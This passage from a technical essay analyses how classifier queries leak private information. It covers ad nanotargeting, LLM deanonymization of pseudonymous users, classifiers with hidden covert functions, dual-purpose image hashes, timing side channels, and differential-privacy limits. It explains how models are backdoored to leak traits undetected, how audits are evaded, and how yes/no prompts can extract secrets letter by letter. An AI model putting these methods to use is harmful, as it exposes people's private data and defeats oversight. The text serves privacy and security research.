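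Facebook never reported an audience smaller than 20 at the time, so the researchers could not see when a set of interests matched only one person. They fitted a curve to the reported audience sizes and extended it down to one. The curve has the form log(audience) = B − A·log(N + 1), where N is the number of interests and A and B are constants, so the audience reaches one when N = 10^(B/A) − 1. By this estimate, a user's 4 rarest interests, or 22 random ones, single them out with a probability of about 90 percent. For a probability of 50 percent, it takes about 3 rare interests or 12 random ones.

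Rare interests narrow the pool quickly, as rare positive answers do in general. The median interest in the data belonged to about 420,000 users, so it gives almost 12 bits of information, and three independent interests of that size should be enough to single out one person. There are probably two reasons why it takes as many as 12 random interests instead. First, popular interests appear on more people's lists, so an interest drawn from somebody's list is usually more common than the median one. Second, people who share one interest also tend to share others, so each new interest excludes fewer people.

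Belonging to a large population gives little protection against being identified. Earlier studies cited by González-Cabañas and colleagues found that the times and places of four phone calls were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a data set of 1.5 million. Singling out someone in a population a thousand times larger takes only ten more bits of information.

The researchers then tried to send ads to three of themselves, with each ad meant to reach only one person. They ran seven campaigns for each person, using between 5 and 22 of that person's interests, chosen at random. Any of Facebook's 2.8 billion users could in principle have received the ads. The table shows how many people each campaign reached, with an asterisk where the intended person was not among them.

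| Interests used | First target | Second target | Third target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,824* | 89,328* | 39,520* |
| 7 | 2,992* | 1,843 | 2,221* |
| 9 | 743 | 1,152 | 749 |
| 12 | 152 | 201 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 21 campaigns reached only the intended person, including eight of the nine that used 18 or more interests. The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 altogether.

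These results fit the estimate well, but they are weaker evidence than 21 separate trials would be. The researchers made each shorter list by removing interests from a longer one, so they tested three people seven times each. Facebook's figures also cover only people who saw the ad, so they could have missed someone who fitted the description but did not log in during the 33 hours that each campaign ran. The estimate itself is based on 2,390 people who chose to install the extension, over 80 percent of them men, so the exact numbers may not hold for Facebook users in general.

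A real attacker would also have to guess the interests, whereas the researchers copied them from Facebook's own lists. The ad reaches only people who have every interest on the list, so one wrong guess excludes the target. If each guess independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, a list of 18 interests would all match the target about 40 percent of the time.

The 20-person threshold that Facebook introduced after Korolova's study did not stop these campaigns. Facebook warned the researchers once that an audience was too narrow, and the warning disappeared when they replaced one interest. Since 2018 Facebook's advertising tool had reported no audience size below 1,000, but advertisers could still reach smaller audiences without knowing how small they were. González-Cabañas and colleagues recommend that Facebook refuse any campaign aimed at fewer than 1,000 active users and limit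 each campaign to fewer than nine interests.

The same group later studied LinkedIn. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) reports that a user's location and five professional skills have a 75 percent chance of singling them out among about 970 million users. ("Non-PII" means information that doesn't identify anyone by itself.) Since the location and skills are public, an attacker can look them up instead of guessing.

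### Predicting traits from other answers

A Facebook Like is another yes/no signal, although a missing Like means little, because the person may never have seen the page. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a statistical model could predict traits such as sexual orientation and political views from people's Likes, often of pages with no obvious connection to the trait. Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a model's judgements of personality became more accurate as the number of Likes grew, so Likes that are weak clues individually can be informative together.

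To learn which Likes go with which traits, such models needed data from many people whose traits the researchers already knew. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) note in *When Ads Become Profiles* that earlier work on other traces, including search logs and public Spotify playlists, also typically required large labelled data sets and specially trained classifiers. A language model has already learned many of these associations from its training text, so someone with no labelled data and little technical skill can now ask it to guess a person's traits.

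Chen and colleagues tested this with the ads people see. They used more than 435,000 ad views, recorded by a browser plug-in that 891 Australian Facebook users had installed. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, first described each ad. It then used the descriptions from one browsing session to predict six traits of the user, including age, gender, education, employment and party preference, and wrote a short explanation. Finally, it combined the explanations from all of a person's sessions, over up to two years, into one profile.

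The model's guesses were better than guesses based on census statistics. They were at least as good as human judges' guesses and cost less than a two-hundredth as much. Chen and colleagues also report that a single session was enough for a useful profile.

The model saw each ad's pictures and text, which contain far more than one bit. But Facebook decides whether to show someone an ad partly by predicting how that person will respond, so the sequence of ads reflects many such predictions. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by categories such as political beliefs, health causes and sexual orientation, yet the model could still infer users' party preferences from the ads they saw. An approval process that rejected every question about politics could fail in the same way if answers to the remaining questions were correlated with politics.

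### Putting names to pseudonymous text

Language models have also made it cheaper to find out who is behind a pseudonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

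Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify than those that link to a LinkedIn profile, whose owners are not trying to hide. They also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. They judged that it identified nine correctly, but could not fully verify this.

Lermen and colleagues compared language models that started from free text with an older baseline method that used yes/no attributes. In one test they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The baseline described every person by 332 yes/no attributes, such as whether they had a connection with a certain programming language, city or employer, and gave more weight to matches on rare attributes. The language models worked from summaries of everything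 a person had disclosed. Both methods could decline to name a match, and the researchers compared them at a setting where 90 percent of the matches they named were correct. At that setting the language models found more than half of the people, while the yes/no method found 0.1 percent.

The baseline's result is very different from what a count of bits would suggest, since 17 yes/no answers can tell 89,000 accounts apart and the baseline had 332. The answers for the two accounts came from different texts, so they could disagree even when they described the same person. For example, somebody may list a former employer on LinkedIn and never mention it on Hacker News. Many of the attributes were probably also a "no" for nearly everyone, so a match on them meant little.

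The researchers split people's histories on the discussion site Reddit in two, with a gap of a year between the halves, and tried to match the halves. Another baseline, which recorded only the Reddit communities a person had posted in, did about as badly on this test. The language models still matched about a third of users when 99 percent of matches had to be correct.

Neither test proves that the baselines failed because the yes/no answers were narrow. The language models had richer information, but they also had a better way of comparing it, since they could match differently worded remarks that referred to the same thing.

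A test with films comes closer to showing how separate facts add up. Lermen and colleagues reduced people's Reddit posts to film reviews, then tried to match each person's reviews in a general film community with their reviews in more specialised ones, among 9,781 users. With 90 percent of matches correct, they found 3.1 percent of the people who had mentioned only one film on both sides, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An opinion about one film tells an attacker very little, but ten are often enough to recognise somebody. (People who mention many films may also write about them in more distinctive ways, so the number of films may not explain the whole difference.)

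### Applying the results to AI classifiers

None of these experiments combined answers from several approved AI classifiers that had read the same person's encrypted messages, so applying their results to a case like Matthew Green's agency means extrapolating. Some of the differences make the agency's task harder, and others make it easier.

Facebook and the dating apps mostly answered from facts that users had entered or that their phones had measured, so the answers were usually right. A classifier that estimates age from messages will make many more mistakes. If each of Korolova's five questions had an independent 10 percent chance of a wrong answer, she would have had a 59 percent chance of getting a "yes" for the right age and a "no" for the other four. More questions could correct some of these errors, but only if the classifiers did not all make the same mistakes.

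Korolova, like Dhondt and colleagues, could also choose questions freely and repeat them as often as she liked. An agency with a short list of approved questions could not search for somebody's age or position by trying one value after another unless the list included those questions. However, its classifiers would read private messages, so they could reveal things that a Facebook advertiser in 2010 could not ask about, such as whether a user had told a friend that she was thinking of leaving her husband.

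The estimates for very large populations are extrapolations even in their original settings. González-Cabañas and colleagues fitted their curve to data with no audience size below 20. Lermen and colleagues matched 68 percent of people in a pool of 1,000 accounts and 55 percent in a pool of 89,000, with 90 percent of matches correct. By extending this trend, they project 45 percent for a million accounts and 27 percent for 100 million.

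How well a set of approved answers would identify an unknown person depends on what the querier can compare them with. If the querier has a second copy of the messages, running the same classifiers on it produces matching labels, as the last section noted. Facebook's interest lists could be compared with its audience counts in a similar way, because both came from the same system. If the querier has to compare the answers with facts gathered elsewhere, disagreements between the two can prevent a match, as they probably did for the 332 attributes.

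Green's agency already knows whose phone it is asking about, so it does not have this problem. The greater danger is that the answers would let it predict things it was never allowed to ask about. The studies of Likes and ads are the closest evidence for this, but Likes are deliberate public gestures and ads are full of pictures and text, while a classifier's flag is not a deliberate gesture and contains no pictures or text. Researchers could test this directly by running a growing number of narrow classifiers over messages from consenting people, giving only the labels to a language model, and measuring how well the model guessed traits that none of the classifiers had covered.

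## What a classifier's answer can carry beyond its label

A reviewer approves a classifier query based on a description, such as "do this person's notes contain hate speech?", but the querier receives the output of a function that may not match the description. Anyone can check the match for a simple rule such as "born before 2008", which reveals whether that is true of the person and whatever follows from it. With an opaque classifier, the reviewer knows only its name and how often it was right in tests. The querier may learn other things from its yes-or-no answer, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the person who built the classifier intended it.

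### Traits correlated with the label

Even an honest and perfectly accurate classifier reveals something about every trait that is correlated with its label. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) gives figures for CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes/no labels for 40 traits. In the training photos, guessing that smiling people have their mouths open and everyone else's are closed is right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always guessing "closed". A correct smile label therefore gives about 0.23 bits of information about whether the person's mouth is open.

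The correlation exists in the population, so no change to the classifier can remove it. A reviewer can estimate it only from data that cover both traits. Such data are easy to get for a smile and an open mouth. But to measure how a fraud flag correlates with religion, somebody would have to know the religion of many people whose messages the classifier had read.

Background facts about a person can make a classifier's answer more revealing. *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites a study of a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes, so an adversary who knew the predicted dose and some background facts about the patient could infer genetic markers. A reviewer might well see a question about dosage as an ordinary clinical one and not realize that the answer can reveal genetic information.

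### Inputs broader than the question needs

The warfarin model needs the genetic markers it receives, but many classifiers receive far more data than they need to answer their question. Suppose a querier wants to know whether somebody is over 18. A program that receives only the date of birth can reveal only what follows from that date, whatever function it computes. But if the program infers age from ten years of messages, it could reveal anything in those messages, and the reviewer has to trust that it reveals only whether the person is over 18.

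Narrowing the input limits what an answer can reveal, even if nobody understands the classifier. The dating apps that discarded exact locations before computing anything were so hard to attack for this reason. The landlord in Shumailov and colleagues' example could give the model a few photographs of the walls and floors instead of a whole day of video. But a question about meaning or intent often has no narrow input. In a fraud investigation, for example, nobody knows beforehand which messages matter.

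A classifier may also use more data than a reviewer can see in the request. *FeatureBleed* (2026) considers services that respond to a routine request by fetching a sensitive attribute from a database, feeding it to the model and returning only a label. The attribute appears in neither the request nor the answer, but an attacker tries to infer it from the label and the response time. In one example, a client submits a target's identity and current location, and the system retrieves earlier sightings and watchlist status, which are not in the request, before deciding which targets come first.

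### A second function trained in on purpose

A provider can also build a leak deliberately. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) compare accidental leaks to side channels in computer security, and deliberate ones to covert channels, which send information secretly. They studied training algorithms that hide training data inside an accurate model. Malekzadeh and colleagues asked whether a classifier could similarly hide a fact about each user in the answer it gives about them.

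In their set-up, a server trains a classifier F for a target attribute y, such as smiling. A user runs F once on private data x and releases only the output. The server also has a secret function G that guesses a sensitive attribute s from this output. They call F δʸ-honest if its accuracy in predicting y is at least δʸ on test cases, and δˢ-curious if G(F(x)) equals s in at least a share δˢ of the same cases. The terms come from cryptography, where an honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but infers as much as it can from what it receives.

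The simplest way to build such a classifier is to train two, one for each attribute, and add 0.8 times the first answer to 0.2 times the second. Each answer is 0 or 1, so the sum is always 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. A user who rounds the sum gets the right label for smiling, the first attribute, while the server can work out both attributes from the unrounded sum.

A user who inspected this program would notice the second classifier. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also looked for attacks using a standard network whose parameters the user can see. One method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the score towards 0 or 1 for people without the sensitive trait and towards the middle for people with it. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 both mean "smiling", but the first also means "without the trait" and the second "with the trait". In another method, the server trains the classifier together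 with a small second network that learns to decode its outputs.

The table shows how often the server could correctly infer a second trait from a smile classifier's output on CelebA. "Raw scores" are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

| Second trait | From an ordinary smile classifier | From a curious one that releases a probability | From a curious one that releases raw scores | From a classifier trained for the trait itself |
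|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Male | 68.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 72.4% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Raw scores gave the server almost as much information about the second trait as a separate classifier for it would have. The user would hardly have noticed, since the ordinary classifier recognised smiles with 92.1 percent accuracy and the curious classifiers did so with 91.7 to 92.4 percent.

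The other data set, UTKFace, has 23,705 faces labeled by age, gender and race. An ordinary classifier that sorted people into two age groups was right 83.0 percent of the time, and the server could use its raw scores to guess whether a person was white, with 62.4 percent accuracy. A curious version was right about age 83.6 percent of the time, and its scores raised the server's accuracy on race to 86.8 percent. When the server had to tell five racial groups apart, it was right 72.5 percent of the time with the curious classifier and 44.7 percent with the ordinary one. A curious classifier for race (white or not) let the server guess gender with 89.4 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent for an ordinary one, and was no less accurate about race.

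Hiding the second trait was harder when the user released only a probability. In this setting, one curious age classifier revealed race with 69.9 percent accuracy. When the server raised this to 84.8 percent, accuracy on age fell to 68.9 percent, a drop that somebody would probably notice. The entropy-based method did better for a race classifier that secretly revealed gender, with 86.6 percent accuracy on race and 83.2 percent on gender.

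Malekzadeh and colleagues write in their introduction that a smile classifier's score can secretly reveal whether a person is white. Their results support this only indirectly, because the main experiments pair smiling with the traits in the table above and test for hidden information about race in age and gender classifiers. However, the method does not depend on which traits are paired.

### Why such a classifier is hard to detect

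An auditor who looks for unusually uncertain outputs may miss a classifier whose scores carry a second fact. Such scores tend to have higher entropy, but the server can penalise entropy during training. In a test with three age groups and three racial groups, average entropy was 0.48 bits for an ordinary age classifier and 0.63 for a curious one that also encoded race and released raw scores. A moderate penalty lowered the curious classifier's entropy to 0.36 bits, below the ordinary one's, but its scores still revealed race with 82.0 percent accuracy, down from 83.0. The penalty reduced disclosure more when curious classifiers released only probabilities. Their accuracy on race fell from 73.3 to 64.5 percent with the same penalty, and to 56.3 percent, about what an ordinary classifier reveals, with a penalty twice as strong.

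An auditor could also run the classifier on people whose sensitive traits are known and check whether its scores predict those traits. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators do this, but they warn that the auditor has to guess which trait the server chose, and that it may even be one no human expert would think of. They mention that neural networks can infer race from chest X-rays, which clinical experts can barely do. They add that the best labelled data usually belong to the companies under suspicion.

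Users can't reliably remove a hidden function from a suspect classifier. Deleting up to half of the parameters did not consistently work. Users might also use their own photos to train a smaller network to imitate the classifier, but that network can acquire the hidden function too. In one test, the original smile classifier revealed gender with 92.7 percent accuracy, and a copy with layers half the size revealed it with 91.6 percent accuracy.

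The attack works only if the provider wants to cheat and chooses the sensitive trait before training. An ordinary binary classifier's output revealed no more about other traits than natural correlations in the data would suggest. The hidden information was also all in the released scores, whereas many proposed queries would release only a yes or a no. *Vicious Classifiers* (Malekzadeh and Gündüz, 2022), a follow-up paper on reconstructing people's input data from a classifier's outputs, again assumes that the server has trained the model for this purpose.

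### What rounding to one bit removes

Rounding removes the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.75, since both become "yes". A cheating provider can then hide a second trait only by making the label wrong for some people. Suppose half of all people smile, half have the sensitive trait, and the two are independent. If the provider guesses that exactly the people labeled "yes" have the trait, a guess can be right only if the trait matches the person's true smile status, which happens for half of all people, or if the label is wrong. If the label is wrong for a share e of people, the guess is right at most 0.5 + e of the time. Guessing the opposite does no better. With a smile classifier that is 92 percent accurate, the provider can therefore guess the trait correctly for at most 58 percent of people, compared with well over 90 percent for some traits when it sees raw scores.

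This limit is an average over everyone, so it gives small groups little protection. For example, the provider of a fraud classifier that flags 1 percent of people could secretly make it flag every member of a group to which 1 person in 10,000 belongs. The classifier's accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, but a flagged person would now have about a 1 percent chance of belonging to the group, a hundred times the chance for a random person. If the group were small enough, no one would see a change in the accuracy figures.

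Several rounded answers can also together recover information that rounding removed. In the scheme where the score is always 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, asking whether the score is above 0.5 reveals the official label. The querier can then learn the second attribute by asking whether the score is above 0.9 if the first answer was yes, or above 0.1 if it was no. There can be good reasons to approve more than one threshold, such as a high one for urgent cases and a low one for routine checks. But a querier who could choose any threshold could find a score to within a thousandth in ten answers, using the same halving strategy that finds a birth date.

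A provider of many classifiers can reveal a secret trait without a second threshold. Suppose 25 classifiers test for 25 unrelated traits, each with 92 percent accuracy, and the provider arranges each one's errors to reveal the same secret trait. Any one label predicts that trait with only 58 percent accuracy. But if the labels are otherwise independent, a majority vote is right about 79 percent of the time with 25 labels and about 95 percent with 101. A reviewer who tested each classifier alone would find only a slight correlation with the secret trait, and might reasonably attribute it to the data.

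Changing the input is another way to learn from rounded answers. *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures* (2019) considers an adversary who can add chosen noise to a hidden image and tries to recover the image from many queries, seeing only whether the classifier's label changes each time. An agency that queries a phone normally cannot edit what is on it, but it could add content of its choosing by sending the owner a message, then query again.

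### Face recognition inside an image matcher

The most relevant experiment on hidden functions in yes/no answers concerns client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks each image for illegal content before the phone encrypts and sends it. The software converts the image into a hash, a short list of numbers designed to be similar for edited copies of the same image. It flags the image if the hash is close enough to one in a database of hashes of known illegal images. Supporters argue that this intrudes very little, because the software can only find copies of images the authorities already know.

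Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a hashing model that also recognised one person's face. They trained it on a million images to match edited copies and, at the same time, on 100 photos of the target person to give those photos similar hashes. They also trained it to give different photos of any other person dissimilar hashes, so that it would not become a general face recogniser. They repeated this for ten targets and compared the results with those of ordinary models.

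| Median result | Ordinary model | Dual-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of edited copies detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of copy matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Share of new photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Share of new photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The detection rate varied considerably between targets, but a single model trained to find all ten still flagged 51.3 percent of their new photos and was no worse at finding copies. Using stricter matching thresholds or reducing each hash to 256 bits barely changed the results.

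The second function stays inactive until someone adds a matching entry to the database. An attacker could add one even if an independent organisation checked that every entry came from an illegal image. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter an illegal image very slightly so that its hash matches the target's face, and to an auditor it would look like any other illegal image. In their tests, which used photos of dogs in place of illegal images, a single altered image worked almost as well as all 100 photos of the target.

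An auditor who had photos of the target would quickly discover the second function, because the system would flag those photos unusually often, but the auditor would have to know whom to look for. The false alarm rate would not reveal it, because the ordinary and dual-purpose systems both flagged between 2,700 and 2,900 harmless images per million when checking them against a million reference images.

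Jain and colleagues assume that the authorities can view every flagged image and see the target in it. A classifier query would release only the flag, which weakens the attack. Since photos of any particular person are rare, a single flag would usually be a false alarm or a real copy. But with the median figures, a photo of the target is about 240 times as likely to raise a flag as a harmless image. Somebody with 100 photos of the target on their phone would generate about 67 flags, whereas 100 other harmless photos would generate fewer than one. A querier who gets an answer for each photo could therefore easily find the target's family and friends.

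### Answers that arrive early or late

A function hidden in a classifier can leak information even to someone who never sees the label. Some neural networks save time on easy inputs by stopping at the first of several exits where the prediction is confident enough. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, trained image classifiers to be confident at one chosen exit if the input had a secret property and unconfident there otherwise. A cloud provider that supplies such a model can infer the property from the response time, even if trusted hardware hides the input, the computation and the answer.

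They tested this on four data sets and ten properties. On average, 79 percent of the inputs the provider flagged had the property, and the provider flagged 71 percent of all the inputs that had it. Accuracy on the official task fell by less than 1.3 percent. Sending every answer after the same fixed delay would close this channel but give up much of the speed gained from early exits.

### When the question is a prompt

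Training a hidden function into a model takes data, skill and control over the model. Jain and colleagues could activate their second function by adding one entry to a database, but only because they had trained it in beforehand. With a language model, the querier only has to type a different question. A reviewer who approves "a language model that answers YES or NO about the user's messages" therefore approves every question that anyone can phrase, including ones that no reviewer would accept.

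Even if a classifier can output only one bit, a querier can ask it any yes/no question. A querier could ask whether the first letter of the user's mother's maiden name is in the first half of the alphabet, then narrow it down with further questions. Five yes/no answers are enough for one letter, so fifty can spell out a ten-letter name. A querier could copy a password or a doctor's note the same way. The model would make some mistakes, but the querier could check doubtful letters with differently worded questions. The querier could do all this without tampering with the model or exceeding the one-bit limit on each output.

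Shumailov and colleagues propose approving each prompt together with an exact version of the model. A querier could then ask only the approved questions, and couldn't spell out names unless somebody approved prompts that do so. Each answer would still not show what evidence the model used. If a prompt asks whether somebody "may be a danger to others", the model may use the person's politics, illness or dialect as evidence. A new version of the model may decide differently, so an update can turn the same prompt into a different question.

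### Counting released bits instead of labels

Adding up the information in the approved labels can underestimate the total disclosed when queries are combined. A reviewer who lists "fraud: no, hate speech: no, tax evasion: yes" has recorded what the querier was supposed to learn. The querier may also have learned correlated traits, a fact hidden in the classifier's pattern of errors, and whatever the model used as evidence. To calculate this additional disclosure, the reviewer would have to know the function the classifier computes.

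The number of released bits is still a valid upper limit on disclosure, because k bits can distinguish at most 2^k cases however the classifier computes them. A deliberately mislabeled classifier can disclose a different fact from the one its label names, but its one-bit answer still carries at most one bit. The limit is therefore unusually useful for opaque classifiers, though it doesn't show which facts the bits disclose.

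A count of the bits disclosed has to cover everything the querier can observe, including error messages and refusals. A probability given to two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, so ten of them can carry up to 67 bits, compared with ten bits for ten yes-or-no labels. A score with ten decimal places has ten billion possible values, enough in theory to give every living person a different number. If the querier can tell from the response time at which of three exit points a network stopped, a yes-or-no answer has six distinguishable outcomes and can carry up to 2.6 bits.

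### What a proof of correct inference adds

Cryptography can make it harder to swap one classifier for another. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Garfinkel mentioned a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll that showed how an agency could prove to the public that it was still following an approved procedure, without publishing the details.

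For neural networks, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of parameters. Each answer then comes with a proof that this model produced it, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes. Such a proof would expose a provider who secretly used another model or invented the answer. The proofs in *NanoZK* (2026) are also meant to catch unannounced changes to the model, such as storing its parameters less precisely. With NanoZK, the provider still sees the user's input unencrypted.

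These proofs still require a great deal of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a computation on 64 tokens, on a machine with 192 processor cores. The same machine generated the response in under a tenth of a second. If proving time grew in proportion to the length of the text, a proof about a million tokens of messages would take 27 days. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses the readiness of AI governance methods, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and classed the proofs as still requiring research and development.

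More efficient proofs would not solve the main problem. A proof shows that the approved model ran, so if that model contains a hidden function, the hidden function ran too. Every honest-but-curious classifier and dual-purpose image matcher would pass. Remote attestation of trusted hardware has the same limit, and Tian and colleagues designed their timing attack for that hardware.

A provider could also prove how its model behaves on test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a model, the client then reveals a set of test cases, and the provider proves how accurate the model is on them. An accuracy proof would not have exposed the curious smile classifiers, which were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. A regulator could ask for a more useful proof, for example that among people with the same true label, those with and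 without a certain trait are flagged equally often. This would catch a hidden function that reveals that trait, but not one that reveals a trait missing from the test or recognises a person whose photos the regulator does not have.

Proofs can also cover how a model was trained. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a way to prove that a model was trained on a committed data set with a stated algorithm. It applies to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and not to neural networks. A similar proof for a neural network would rule out the extra term that Malekzadeh and colleagues added to the training objective. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give some types of model a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even if the trainer must use a prescribed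 algorithm and data and controls only the randomness.

A proof of correct inference is better suited to enforcing a limit on the number of bits disclosed. It can establish that an approved model ran with an approved prompt and that the last step rounded the score to a single bit. With such a proof for every answer and a complete log of the answers, an auditor can calculate the most that the answers could have disclosed, without knowing what the model really computes. The proof doesn't cover response times, so the operator would have to hold them constant by other means.

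## What a differential-privacy budget can cap

Capping the number of released bits limits how many cases a querier can tell apart, but a single exact bit can still reveal with certainty that somebody has HIV. Differential privacy limits how strongly the answers can support any conclusion about a person by requiring the system to answer partly at random.

The definition compares two databases that differ in only one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

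Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come from M's random choices, and e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the output can't depend on anyone's data. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make any output at most 10.5 percent more likely. When the database contains only one person's messages, x and x′ can be any two collections of messages that person might have.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains why the randomness is essential. If a deterministic algorithm gives different answers on two databases, then changing the first into the second one record at a time must change the answer at some step. So there are two databases that differ in only one person's record and produce different answers. Anyone who knows that the real database is one of those two learns from the answer which record the person has. The exact answers that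 most proposals for classifier queries assume therefore have no finite ε, unless the answer is the same for everyone.

### How far the answers can shift the odds

By Bayes' rule, a querier who sees some answers should multiply the odds of a claim by the ratio of the answers' probability if the claim is true to their probability if it is false. If the system answers questions about one person's messages, differential privacy keeps this ratio at or below e^ε for every claim about that person.

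The claim can concern something nobody asked about, such as whether the person is religious. The probability of the answers, given that the person is religious, is an average over the collections of messages a religious person might have. Each probability in that average is at most e^ε times the probability of the same answers for any other collection, so the average is at most e^ε times the corresponding average for people who aren't religious. The table shows what this allows.

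| Total ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | A probability of 1% can rise to at most | A probability of 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 4.6 | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

The querier can't get past these limits by analyzing the answers further, even with a language model. Dwork and Roth call this immunity to post-processing, which means that no computation on the output alone can make it less private.

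In a database of many people, the guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so this isn't a leak under differential privacy. A querier could also learn from a differentially private study of messages which writing habits are associated with depression, and then apply that to anybody whose writing is public.

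### One person's whole record, or less

A value of ε means little until we know what counts as a record. Dwork and Roth describe a film recommendation system that could hide either a single rating or a person's whole viewing history. If it hides only single ratings, it may still reveal that someone loves westerns.

A guarantee for each message can be much weaker for a fact that appears in many messages. Suppose a system guarantees ε = 0.1 for each message, and somebody has written 100 messages about an illness. Changing each message can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^0.1, so the limit for all 100 is e^10, or about 22,000. Likewise, a guarantee of ε for each person becomes 4ε for what the answers reveal about a household of four.

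Protecting single events also does little to hide a change in habits. Dwork and Roth imagine a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst might conclude that he has diabetes, although no single purchase reveals much. When the concern is a profile of a person, the appropriate unit of protection is everything the system holds about that person, over the whole period in which it answers questions.

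Some definitions of differential privacy compare a database that contains a person's record with one that lacks it, while others compare two databases that differ only in the contents of that record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition may weaken to 2ε under the second.

### Why the classifier can stay opaque

A system can enforce a differential-privacy guarantee without anyone understanding the classifier, as long as it adds noise after the classifier runs and one person's data can change the result by only a limited amount. Suppose a classifier labels each person 0 or 1, and the system publishes the number of ones. Changing one person's record changes the count by at most 1, whatever function the classifier computes. This maximum change is called the query's sensitivity.

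The system then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Changing the true count by 1 changes the density of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

A differential-privacy budget also limits hidden functions. The raw scores of one curious smile classifier revealed the user's sex with 97 percent accuracy. If the operator had clipped each score to a range from 0 to 1 and added Laplace noise with a scale of 10, ε would have been 0.1, and nobody could have used a score to guess with more than 52.5 percent accuracy whether a person had a trait that half of all people have. A limit on the total would still hold if a provider spread a secret trait over the errors of 101 classifiers. But the official label suffers just as much, because noise of about 10 on a scale from 0 to 1 also hides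 whether the person is smiling.

The guarantee holds only if the operator meets several conditions. Raw scores have no upper limit, so the operator must cut them to a fixed range. Each person's messages must affect only that person's label. This condition fails if the prompt is "flag the most suspicious 1 percent", because one new suspect pushes somebody else off the list. It also fails if the provider trains the classifier on the same people's messages without further protection. The querier must not see response times or error messages that depend on the data. Dwork and Roth also warn that when a computer rounds the noise, some outputs may become possible for one database and impossible for its neighbour, which destroys the guarantee.

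### Adding up many answers

If two algorithms use independent noise, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply to e^(ε₁+ε₂). This gives the basic composition rule that the total ε of several queries is at most the sum of their separate values. The rule applies to all answers about a person, even when the querier chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. One hundred queries at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10.

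The earlier sections described classifiers that each revealed nothing about a secret but together revealed it completely. Basic composition prevents this because the sum of the separate ε values always limits the total disclosed, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out how the answers interact.

The basic rule is often pessimistic because it assumes that every answer has the largest possible privacy loss. The privacy loss from an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two databases. In the example, each loss lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and random noise makes some losses negative, so they partly cancel out. Dwork and Roth show that the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about 0.0105 per answer, or 1.05 for 100 answers. The probability that the total loss exceeds its average by more than 5.26 is at most one in a million.

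Adding 1.05 and 5.26 gives about 6.3. In general, the advanced composition rule states that k queries at ε together cost at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a small probability that the loss exceeds this limit. The definition then becomes Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ. For small ε, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries instead of the number itself.

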